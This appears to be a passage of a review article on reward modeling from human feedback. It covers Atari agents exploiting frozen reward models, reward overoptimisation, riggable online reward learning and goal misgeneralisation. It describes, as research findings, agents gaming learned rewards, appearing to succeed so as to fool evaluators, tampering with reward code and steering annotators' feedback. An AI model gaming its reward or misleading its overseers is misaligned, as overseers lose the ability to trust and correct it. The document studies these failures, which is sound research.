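Researchers have not settled on a replacement for summed reward as a model of human preferences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human feedback by comparing whole runs, because labels based on the summed reward of short clips don't match human judgements. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret, on the grounds that people watching a clip can extrapolate what comes next.

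Another option is to keep the formula and change how people answer, as the 2017 team tried to do by telling contractors to ignore how the agent had reached its situation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with the delivery game. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people's answers towards summed reward. The shift was statistically significant but small, and each group had nine people.

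Training people to calculate summed reward had a clearer effect on their answers, but the rewards learned from those answers were comparatively poor, which the researchers attribute to the information that summed-reward labels leave out. In a further experiment with ten people per group, they taught the calculation in the delivery game and then collected preferences in a different game. The training still moved answers towards summed reward, but the trained group's answers fitted the summed-reward model less closely than an untrained group's answers fitted the regret model.

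## What happens when the reward model stops being updated?

In the main experiments of both Atari papers, people or the synthetic oracle kept labelling the agent's latest play throughout training. Each paper also reports an experiment in which the labelling stopped. Christiano and colleagues (2017) stopped it before the agent began to learn, and Ibarz and colleagues (2018) stopped it after a full, successful training run. Some agents in each experiment went wrong, for partly different reasons.

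### Labels on early play only

In one of the 2017 ablations, the oracle gave all its labels, 5,000 for an Atari game, at the start of training, and the agent then trained without any more. The agent performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues argue that an agent visits different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, for example, a beginner playing at random misses most balls and rarely wins a point. Most of the informative pairs of clips will therefore differ in whether the agent lost a point, and the model can learn from them that a ball passing the agent's own paddle is bad. It gets few or no examples of a ball passing the opponent's paddle. An agent that returns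 every ball but never scores then receives close to the highest reward this model can give.

The model's knowledge of Pong was correct but incomplete. More labels on random play would probably have changed little, because random play rarely contains the missing events. The team concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent is learning, not all in advance.

### A finished reward model and a new agent

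Ibarz and colleagues started with a much better reward model, taken from their best run with the full schedule of 6,800 labels, which covered play from the start of training to the end. They froze this model and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step and so might have been expected to learn faster. Ibarz and colleagues took this as a sign that training an agent and its reward model together is not a problem in itself.

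In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. As training went on, the frozen model's predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the model rated highly but earned little in the game.

The 2017 result shows that labels on early play can leave out what matters later, and the 2018 result shows that even labels from every stage of one agent's training may not be enough to train another. Neither shows that a finished agent gets worse when labelling stops, because an agent that has also stopped learning can't discover new exploits. The 2018 experiment both froze the reward model and replaced the agent, and the paper reports no test that would separate the two effects, such as continuing to train the original agent on the frozen model.

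### How an agent finds the errors

The reward model learns from labelled clips. In situations unlike those clips, its output depends on how the network happens to generalise, and may be too high or too low. The agent tends to avoid situations where the output is too low, but reinforcement learning makes it return more often to those where the output is too high. Even rare overestimates can therefore come to shape the agent's behaviour.

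This is why a reward model can predict preferences accurately and still be a poor target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, describes a tension between estimating an objective from data and then optimising it, because optimisation changes the data the objective has to cover.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives a simple example of a reward model that fits its data but has learned the wrong rule. The researchers trained a network to predict the true reward directly, without preference labels, from an expert's play in a small grid world. Its outputs closely matched the true reward there. But in a new version of the world containing an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would have led the agent to that object, even though reaching it earned nothing.

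In the 2018 experiment, the new agent also had far more time to find errors in its reward model. The original agent's reward model changed every 100,000 steps, while the new agent trained on one fixed model for 50 million steps, 500 times as long.

Ibarz and colleagues identify imprecise timing as one weakness in their reward models that agents exploited. The models tracked the game score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, so a model could give roughly the right total reward but at the wrong moments.

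Suppose an agent scores by taking a key from a ledge, and the key then disappears. In every labelled clip that shows this, the agent stands beside the key for five steps and then takes it. An accurate reward model would output 1 when the agent takes the key. A badly timed one might output 0.2 for each of the five steps beside the key and 0 when the agent takes it. Both models give the clip a total of 1, so they predict the same preferences, and the existing labels can't show which is right.

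An agent trained on the badly timed model gets the most predicted reward by leaving the key alone. If it stays on the ledge, it collects 0.2 at every step, or 5 over a 25-step clip and 200 over 1,000 steps. Its total predicted reward keeps rising while its game score stays at zero. This resembles the reward pits that trapped agents in the experiments with human annotators, but here every label is correct.

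### How new labels close a loophole

If labelling continues in the invented example, some clips will soon show the agent standing on the ledge. Suppose the program pairs one of these with a clip of the agent taking the key. The predicted totals are 5 for the ledge clip and 1 for the key clip, so the reward model gives a probability of 0.98 that the annotator will prefer the ledge clip. The annotator chooses the key clip. Training on that label lowers the model's output for standing on the ledge, raises its output for taking the key, or does both.

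Ibarz and colleagues compare this process to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples chosen to fool it. The agent's search for reward turns up the model's errors, and the labels correct them.

One label may not be enough, partly because the allowance for random answers also weakens correct labels that contradict a confident prediction. When the totals differ by 4, as in the example, the allowance cuts the label's effect on the gap to about a quarter. Wider gaps reduce the effect further, though Ibarz and colleagues also penalised large predicted rewards, which should help keep gaps small.

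The exploit must also be common enough to appear in the clips. The labelling schedule implies roughly 50 new pairs per 100,000 steps at the start of training and about five by the end. The program chose clips at random, so if an exploit took up a tenth of the agent's play late in training, about one of those five pairs would show it.

"Online" feedback was therefore not immediate. The human annotators' sessions were about six hours apart. In that time the agent took about 1.2 million steps, equivalent to 22 hours of play at normal speed. The reward model kept training on its existing labels between sessions, but it learned nothing about the agent's latest behavior.

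With online feedback, agents still sometimes exploited errors in the reward model, but for shorter periods. Ibarz and colleagues saw cases in which the score fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. A temporary failure matters little in an Atari game, but it could matter a great deal for a robot learning in a real kitchen.

### Does online feedback prevent reward hacking?

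Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. They concluded that keeping a person in the training loop "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games", but the evidence supports a narrower claim.

The paper plots predicted reward rising as the score falls in one run for each of the three games. Collapses this large are unlikely to be chance, and a poor choice of reward model doesn't explain them either, because the team started from its best ones. But the claim that online feedback prevents hacking depends on the absence of hacking in the other runs, and most settings had only three runs per game.

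Most of those runs also used the oracle, which can't be misled by appearances, so they show the effect of continued labeling from a reliable source. A human labeler may be less reliable.

The agents that dropped the ball in Pong and Breakout to get an easy hit are a possible counterexample, because people were still labelling their play. If the annotators valued hits above points, the reward model had learned their preference correctly, so this was not the same fault as in the frozen models. But the agents still got high predicted reward for play that nobody wanted, and continued feedback did not stop it.

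Finally, Atari exploits are easy to see. Everything relevant is on the screen, and a clip of less than two seconds is often enough to show that the agent is achieving nothing. By contrast, evaluators giving feedback on OpenAI's simulated robot thought it was grasping an object when it only appeared to be. Online labels can correct the errors that a labeller notices, and the Atari experiments mostly tested such errors.

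### Reusing a learned reward

The 2018 paper covered the frozen-model test in about half a page. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied the same problem more systematically. It called the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and a new agent that trains on the frozen model the relearner.

Their main experiment used the simulated Half-Cheetah robot, with 2,000 synthetic labels in every run. The team varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each, which gave 50 relearning runs.

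More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. With 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips showed the robot running well, whereas with 1 million they covered good and bad movement more evenly. A new agent starts out moving badly, so it needs a reward that helps it improve from there. The researchers suggest that the reward model had fitted the high-reward clips too closely and gave poor guidance elsewhere, though they did not test this separately.

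This finding complicates the case for online feedback. Labels collected on the current agent's behavior help correct that agent's exploits, but they can leave the reward model with too little data on how a beginner plays. The 2018 protocol kept its early labels, which should have reduced this problem, yet new agents trained with its frozen reward models still failed in three games.

A second experiment shows that the design of the reward model can matter a lot. An agent on a 20-by-20 grid earned reward for staying in one of two rooms connected by a narrow gap. The samplers mostly stayed in the right room, so there were few labels for the left one, and single reward models sometimes gave parts of it very high values by accident. With these models, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the team averaged five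 reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

Averaging helps because separately trained networks are unlikely to make the same accidental error in the same place. If one of five models gives a worthless square a value of 10 and the others give it 0, the average is only 2. The samplers' own performance barely changed, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown the benefit. The ensemble that Ibarz and colleagues dropped in 2018 might have made their frozen models harder to exploit, but a grid-world experiment can't establish whether it would have been enough.

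McKinney and colleagues tested only simple environments, and in a smaller grid world, longer sampler training did not make the relearners worse. They acknowledge that the Atari failures may have a different cause. They argue more broadly that a reward which works only for the agent trained alongside it isn't really a learned reward function, so the method is better described as a way to learn a policy. The distinction matters a lot to someone who wants to reuse the reward with a better learning algorithm, but little to someone who only wants that one policy.

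### Measuring the rise and fall

A frozen reward model can still be useful for a while. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how long, using language models at OpenAI. In their experiments, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores the whole answer.

A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models, which stayed fixed, and treated the larger model's score as the true reward. This score rose at first and later fell.

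For reinforcement learning, the researchers found that a simple formula fitted the true reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those it gave before training. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and a larger $\beta$ makes the score turn down sooner. With natural logarithms, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. (The formula breaks down very close to $d = 0$.)

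Larger reward models and more labels gave higher true scores and less overoptimisation, the team's term for training past the point where the true reward starts to fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies started from a higher score and gained less, but did not exploit the reward model more. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

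Stopping optimisation at the right moment is hard in practice because only the true reward peaks. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that optimising a fixed reward model almost always improves the predicted reward, whether or not people would still prefer the results.

Gao and colleagues also showed why random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Answers with a higher predicted reward then score higher partly because they are better and partly because of noise. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of predicted reward brings half a point of true reward on average. The true reward rises more slowly than the predicted reward, but it never falls. A fall requires another kind of error, such as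 when a reward model is fairly accurate on ordinary answers but badly wrong on unusual ones that the policy learns to produce.

The study does not say how far a policy can safely move for a given number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, and that later research has often taken the reward model as given.

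### Refreshing the reward model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether new labels solve the problem. They ran four rounds of training with small language models. In each round, a larger model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the team trained a new reward model and then a policy. Most results are averages over eight runs.

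After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point scored below zero on the true reward. After four rounds, policies that had moved equally far still scored above zero, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between predicted and true reward shrank with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

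Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best, but the gain could have come from having more labels, since the reward model had four times as many by the fourth round as in the first. Refreshing the reward model also helped when the team kept the number of labels constant, either by using only the newest labels or by drawing a fixed number from all the rounds. This is better evidence that labels on recent behaviour help in their own right, although the version with only the newest labels had four runs instead of eight.

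When each round continued from the previous policy, some policies that had gone wrong never recovered, even with a better reward model. This was partly because long training had made their answers less varied, leaving fewer alternatives to try. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents did recover from their temporary exploits, but recovery isn't automatic. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it discarded what the policy had learned since.

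These labels came from a model, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the same errors. In some tasks, a program can provide new labels instead. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model throughout training on mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, a rule-based checker selected a correct solution from the policy's latest attempts, and another language model rewrote it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learned to score the correct version higher.

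The checker suited this purpose because it rarely accepted a wrong solution. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, although it missed 204 other correct ones. Hong and colleagues report that their method outperformed training with a fixed reward model and training with the checker alone. The advantage was modest, at 0.54 percent in average accuracy on one model. The method also requires automatic answer checking, which isn't available for the tasks that motivated reward modeling.

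*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a failure much like the one in Atari. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy kept producing them until training collapsed. The paper proposes giving the reward model information from inside the policy's network so that it can adapt as the policy changes. This information differed measurably when the policy was exploiting the reward.

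### The case against learning online

Updating the reward during training carries its own risk. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) accept that a person can correct the reward as the agent discovers exploits. But they warn that if the agent's behaviour affects the feedback that determines its future reward, the agent may gain by steering that feedback towards a reward that is easier to earn. Two of the four authors, Leike and Legg, had worked on both Atari papers.

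The paper calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward it learns on average. The safest kind is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward depends only on facts about the world. The agent can discover those facts but can't change what they imply about its goal.

The researchers illustrated the difference with an agent on a small grid that must learn whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money earns a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, and collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if the goal is medicine. The agent learns its goal by visiting a parent, and every move reduces its reward by 0.1. If it visits neither parent, it gives each goal equal weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it visits her.

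| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its reward under the correct goal | Reward of the agent that can't influence its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 2.45 on average | 5.0 on average |

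When both parents would say doctor, the agent does better by its own measure if it doesn't ask. Without an answer, the money is worth half of 10, or 5, but after an answer the most the agent can get is 1. In the first case, it makes a pointless trip to its mother because only her answer will make the money worth the full 10. The trip lowers its reward by 0.4 whichever goal is correct. The paper proves that every riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss if the possible rewards are suitably relabelled.

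The proposed remedy is to define the goal as the reward the agent *would* have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy, so that its actual behaviour has no influence on the goal. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the remedy requires people to settle a great deal in advance. This conflicts with Ibarz and colleagues' answer to reward hacking, which was to let people correct the reward as problems appeared.

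The Atari results don't settle this disagreement, because the Atari agents had little opportunity to rig what the reward model learned. Armstrong and colleagues' agent plans using information about how its actions affect the reward it will end up with. The Atari agents were trained to maximise the current reward model's output, could not see the annotators or their labels, and were not rewarded for making a later reward model give higher scores. The danger grows if an agent can predict how its behaviour will change the feedback and is rewarded in training for the effects of that change. It could then have an incentive to mislead the annotator, which is a form of reward tampering.

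## What did DeepMind propose in 2018?

The Atari experiments tested reward modeling in games that already kept a score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues considered whether the method could also train agents for tasks that have no score, such as answering email, writing software or running a business. They offered the paper as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether the method scales, and warned readers not to treat it as a plan that would produce aligned agents if carried out.

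### One agent and one user

Leike and colleagues wanted to know how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", which they called the agent alignment problem. In their formal version, the agent acts in an environment and communicates with a user. They left the form of communication open, so it could be demonstrations, scores, comparisons or ordinary language. A solution is a policy whose behaviour matches the user's intentions, so two users may need different solutions in the same environment.

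The agent needs to know these intentions because surprising behaviour can be good or bad. In a game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which no human would have recommended, and turned the game in its favour. The CoastRunners boat also did something no human player would have done. An agent that only copied people would have produced neither behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike said the crucial difference was the goal of the task. AlphaGo's move helped to win the game, while the boat never finished the race.

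The paper leaves out whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh one user's wishes against another's, and when an agent should disobey. Leike and colleagues called these questions obviously important but claimed that their approach would work for any user and any ethical view, given enough feedback.

The team set three aims for the method. It should be scalable, so that it keeps working when agents outperform people in many fields. It should be economical, because developers will be tempted to build unaligned agents if aligned ones cost more or perform worse. It should also be pragmatic. The team wanted agents it could confidently call more aligned than current ones, even if they didn't deserve complete trust, just as physicists can fly people to the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces.

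The pragmatic aim is in slight tension with the scalable one. Leike and colleagues noted that how much misalignment is tolerable depends on an agent's ability. An agent could be better aligned than today's systems and still not be aligned well enough for its abilities.

### Separating the goal from the behaviour

Like the Atari experiments, the proposal separates a reward model, which learns what to achieve, from a policy, which learns how to achieve it. Researchers can then swap in a more capable agent as algorithms improve, though the frozen-model experiments suggest that the new agent would still need fresh labels. They can also check separately whether the reward model has captured the goal and whether the agent pursues it.

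Leike and colleagues hoped reward modeling would solve a class of safety problems at once. An agent might resist being switched off, break things unrelated to its task, cheat when nobody is watching, escape the limits on where it can act, or build other agents to help it. Other researchers had studied such problems one at a time. Leike and colleagues proposed teaching the agent a reward that penalises all of them, reasoning that people can recognise such behaviour even if they can't define it.

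### Two assumptions

The proposal assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can learn what others want, and neural networks had already learned concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as how cats look different from dogs. Some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case learning is the only option.

The team acknowledged that neural networks do badly on data unlike their training data, and that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make them fail. It thought these problems were relevant but did not contradict the assumption. That is reasonable for a claim about what may eventually be possible, but the comparison with cats and dogs makes reward models look more reliable than they are. Reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards whatever the reward model scores too highly, whereas people don't normally train an agent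 to seek out the pictures that an image classifier gets wrong.

The other assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In the interview, Leike gave the example of a backflip, which he could recognise in a video but not perform. Leike and colleagues also gave a mathematical example. With known methods, it can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that this kind of gap is real, but that doesn't establish whether it also exists for tasks such as running a business.

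The team admitted that the assumption fails when there are very few possible outcomes, as with a yes-or-no question, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. They proposed asking for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. This helps only if the user can spot a persuasive explanation that is wrong.

Other outcomes, such as machine code or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem, are too technical, too large or too slow to appear for a person to judge unaided. The team proposed that agents trained earlier help the user evaluate these outcomes, and called this approach recursive reward modeling. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that even this approach would probably not suit moral philosophy. A reader can judge whether a book on ethics is original and interesting, but Leike didn't know a good way to evaluate whether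 it changes people's values in the right direction.

### Does a suitable reward exist?

Leike and colleagues justified their hope of solving so many problems with one learned reward by arguing that a suitable reward exists. An agent's history is everything it has done and observed so far. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If $H$ is not empty, we can define a reward function that gives the agent a positive reward every few steps if its history is in $H$, and zero otherwise. Any policy that is optimal for this reward will produce a history in $H$.

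The argument works because a history contains the whole past, so an agent can't make up for a bad act later. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that always behaves as intended has a return of 100. An agent that collects ten rewards and then breaks a vase has a return of about 9.6, because every later history includes the broken vase and so earns no reward.

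Strictly, the argument requires a policy that is guaranteed to stay in $H$ whatever happens by chance. No policy is guaranteed to do so if $H$ excludes all broken vases and wind might knock over the vase no matter what the agent does. An easy fix is to count only the damage that the agent causes.

A more serious limitation is that the argument defines the reward using $H$, which nobody has a description of. It therefore answers only the objection that no reward could express what the user wants. Leike and colleagues listed the problems that remain. The reward model may be unable to represent this reward. The Atari reward models, for instance, received only the last four screens as input, so they could not have penalised an agent for something it broke a minute earlier. Even a model that could represent the reward might need more labels than anyone can supply, or might generalise wrongly to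 unlabelled histories. Finally, an agent trained on exactly the right reward might still not learn to behave well enough.

### Five challenges

These gaps correspond closely to the five challenges that the team expected when applying the method to harder tasks.

One challenge is the amount of feedback. With unlimited labels of the right kind, even a lookup table could store the correct reward, so the difficulty is to generalise from the labels a project can afford. Leike and colleagues estimated the cost of annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours of video. At ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 an hour, it would cost $50 million.

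Labels can also cover the wrong situations, a problem the team called feedback distribution. A reward model should be accurate about situations the agent has never visited, so that it steers the agent towards good ones and away from bad ones. The 2017 reward models that learned only from early play had this problem.

Reward hacking is the challenge the Atari experiments had shown most clearly. In Hero, players get points for shooting spiders. Leike described in the interview how an agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away so that the shot missed. The reward model gave a high reward because a hit seemed imminent, and since the spider survived, the agent could repeat this many times. The team called this kind of failure "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

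Reward hacking also includes tampering with the process that computes the reward. In Super Mario World, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score. Preventing this would require more secure software rather than a more accurate reward model. The team conceded that the known examples of tampering were somewhat contrived.

Some outcomes are unacceptable even once. A researcher can restart a simulation after a disaster, but a cooking robot must not learn which ingredients are poisonous by serving them. Ordinary feedback comes too late to prevent such outcomes because the agent receives it only after acting.

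The last challenge is the *reward-result gap*, the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent seems to be pursuing. The second reward is the one that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the agent's policy. The gap can arise because rewards are rare or badly scaled, the agent explores too little, or the environment changes. This description fits Hester and colleagues' agent without demonstrations, which trained on the real score of Montezuma's Revenge and still earned almost nothing.

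### Ten approaches

The next table shows which challenges Leike and colleagues hoped each of their ten approaches would ease.

| Approach | What it involves | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | Labelling the agent's current behaviour throughout training | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward hacking |
| Off-policy feedback | Judging situations the agent has not reached, perhaps from a description | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
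| Existing data | Learning about human intentions from videos and text | Amount of feedback |
| Hierarchical feedback | Judging details and the whole separately, such as a novel's spelling and its plot | Amount of feedback |
| Natural language | Giving goals and feedback in words | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Having the agent predict outcomes and rate them with the reward model before it acts | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
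| Side-constraints | Learning which actions to block outright | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Adversarial training | Training agents to look for failures, which the user then labels | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap |
| Uncertainty estimates | Having the reward model indicate when it may be wrong, so that the agent can ask or act cautiously | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |
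| Inductive bias | Designing networks that tend to generalise in the intended way | Amount of feedback, feedback distribution, reward-result gap |

Side-constraints block an action instead of penalising it, because an agent may accept a penalty to get a larger reward, as the Atari agents did in Seaquest. But the user then has to know which actions are dangerous.

Model-based agents could help prevent tampering. If an agent rates each possible future with its present reward model, it gains nothing by altering that model. The entry on inductive bias is there because standard networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so they could assign an enormous reward to a very unusual situation.

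Some of these approaches make another challenge worse. Adversarial training finds failures, but the user has to review each one, so it might fix the reward model and still need more labels than people can provide. The team presented all ten approaches as directions to explore, and only online feedback had much support from the Atari experiments.

### How would anyone know it had worked?

A user would still need evidence that a particular agent is aligned. Leike and colleagues hoped developers would eventually produce safety certificates that could convince an outsider, such as a score on a secret set of tests or a proof that a computer can check.

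Part of their answer was to design systems that are easier to check. If evaluating behavior is easier than producing it, a reward model should be easier to understand than a policy, and researchers can test the reward model against the user's labels. The team also suggested splitting the policy into one part that would write a readable plan, such as a recipe or a business plan, and another that would carry out the plan once the user approved it.

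Tests could use labels kept out of training, simulated environments built to provoke particular failures, or attackers who try to make the agent misbehave. Interpretability research might show what happens inside the networks, though in 2018 most networks were still black boxes.

Formal verification would go further by proving that a network has some property. Researchers had done this for networks with more than a million parameters. But a proof needs a precise statement of the property, and if a learned model supplies that statement, the proof is only as reliable as that model. A network trained to pass verification might also exploit mistakes in the statement, much as the Atari agents exploited frozen reward models. The team also wrote that there was a "dire lack" of theoretical guarantees about what deep networks will learn.

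### Why not another method?

Leike and colleagues thought their direction was the most promising, but they encouraged work on the alternatives and did not consider all of them inferior for every purpose.

Imitation needs experts and has difficulty surpassing them. The team also pointed out that some of what makes an expert good may not show up in the expert's actions, for example when a scientist solves a problem by noticing that it resembles one in another field. The team still considered imitation a strong alternative as a stepping stone, since imitators might become research assistants that help with alignment.

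In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed in 2016, the user and the agent play a game in which both try to maximise the user's reward. Both start with the same beliefs about what that reward might be, but then only the user sees it. The user's actions therefore serve partly to inform the agent.

Leike and colleagues objected that somebody has to specify the starting beliefs, which may be no easier than specifying a reward. They also thought the game leaves out the main difficulty, which is that real users are not fully aware of what they want. A user who could observe their own reward could hand it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Still, they adopted the idea of an agent that pursues a reward it cannot observe directly.

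A third alternative is to train short-sighted, or *myopic*, agents, which maximise only the feedback for their current action, as TAMER does. Such agents may be safer, because a strategy like disabling an off switch usually takes several steps to bring any benefit. However, short-sighted training hands the credit assignment problem back to the user, who also becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm, and it makes something like AlphaGo's move much less likely.

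### Is the user's judgement safe?

Readers began discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong the day after it came out, under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post announcing it. One of them, Wei Dai, argued that an agent can't safely assume its user's judgement is sound. We know that people judge sensibly only in a fairly narrow range of conditions. A very intelligent agent might change the user's surroundings so much and so fast that the user's judgement becomes unreliable, and the agent would then learn from bad feedback.

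Leike replied that this was "an obviously important problem" that DeepMind was thinking about, but that it was outside the scope of the paper. He wrote that people in the training loop would need to notice when their judgement was unreliable, and then turn to some other process or ask for help. The paper focused on one agent and one user because the team considered that case the hardest technical part of alignment.

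Dai did not accept this division. He imagined an AI user whose goal gives sensible answers in a narrow range of situations and a mixture of "I don't know" and random answers in all others. Suppose a second agent optimises that goal and ends up in a situation where the answers are random. By a simple definition of alignment, it is aligned with its user, though many people would find that unacceptable. Dai concluded that one can't properly define the problem of aligning one agent to one user without saying how to handle the user's failings.

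Dai is right about the definition. If alignment means following the user's intentions, it has no clear meaning where the user has no reliable intentions. Uncertainty estimates can show that the reward model has seen too few labels, but they won't reveal that a user is consistently wrong, because the user's labels will be consistent and the model will learn them with low uncertainty.

Leike's restriction makes more sense as a choice about what to work on first. Dai himself suggested reading it this way: researchers would first learn to align an agent with a user they assume to be safe, and build tools for the full problem. He asked only that they say plainly what would remain unsolved, so that alignment does not look easier than it is.

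### Can a correct reward teach the wrong goal?

A different objection applies even if the user's judgement and the reward model are both correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with a game in which an agent gets a reward only for collecting a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent learns to go to the end, and it keeps doing so when the coin is somewhere else.

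Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind defined this failure more generally in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). An agent misgeneralises its goal if, in a new situation, it still has the abilities needed to do what its designers intended, but competently does something else that also fitted its training. An agent that merely gets stuck or acts at random doesn't count.

In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its rewards. Because it was good at following, it did far worse than an agent acting at random.

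The reward-result gap described in 2018 could already include such cases. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective designers intend, the one they use in training, and the one that best describes what the agent does. Reward gaming arises from a difference between the first two. Goal misgeneralisation is a difference between the training objective and the agent's behaviour, which is also where Leike and colleagues located the reward-result gap. They listed changes in the environment among its causes.

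But they mostly described the gap as a failure to optimise well enough, because of poor exploration or stalled training. Leike took the same view in 2019, saying that one still needs an agent that is good at optimising the reward and that many people were working on better agents. He described the related worry about mesa-optimisers (trained networks that carry out their own search for ways to reach a goal) as an open question. Better optimisation doesn't necessarily help with goal misgeneralisation, since a more skilful agent would follow the bad partner more efficiently.

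The objection also weakens one proposal for establishing trust. Leike and colleagues wrote that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimising for. In the coin game, we understand the reward perfectly but would still be wrong about the agent's goal. We couldn't discover the mistake by watching it train, because collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level look the same during training.

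Shah and colleagues cautioned that they had deliberately designed many of their examples, so these don't show how often the problem occurs. When the reward comes from people, it can be hard to tell whether the problem has occurred at all. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even about harmful things, which its trainers didn't want. But labellers were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so the reward itself may have favoured such answers.

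Later experiments are more systematic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then observed which of two objects each agent went to first. They gave every object a score and predicted the agents' choices from these scores, using the logistic formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for people's choices. In about 90 percent of pairs not used to fit the scores, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about objects that training had given them no guidance about.

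Some agents trained on one object and then on another continued to value features of the first. This matters for reward modeling because online feedback keeps changing the reward, and correcting the reward model may not completely remove a goal the agent learned from an earlier version. However, the mazes are very different from that setting, and Brown and Young did not use a learned reward.

Language models can fail in a similar way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. On new problems with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 percent of the time and got 31 percent right, compared with 82 percent after training on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models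 were mostly unaffected. Further training on shuffled options removed the bias from some models but only reduced it in others.

Some of the models still worked out the correct number and then chose A. Estimates of how often this happened vary widely by method. For one Qwen2.5 model, the estimate was 19 percent of answers using a numerical check and 66 percent using another language model as judge. The experiment is also an extreme case, since no training example distinguished the right answer from option A.

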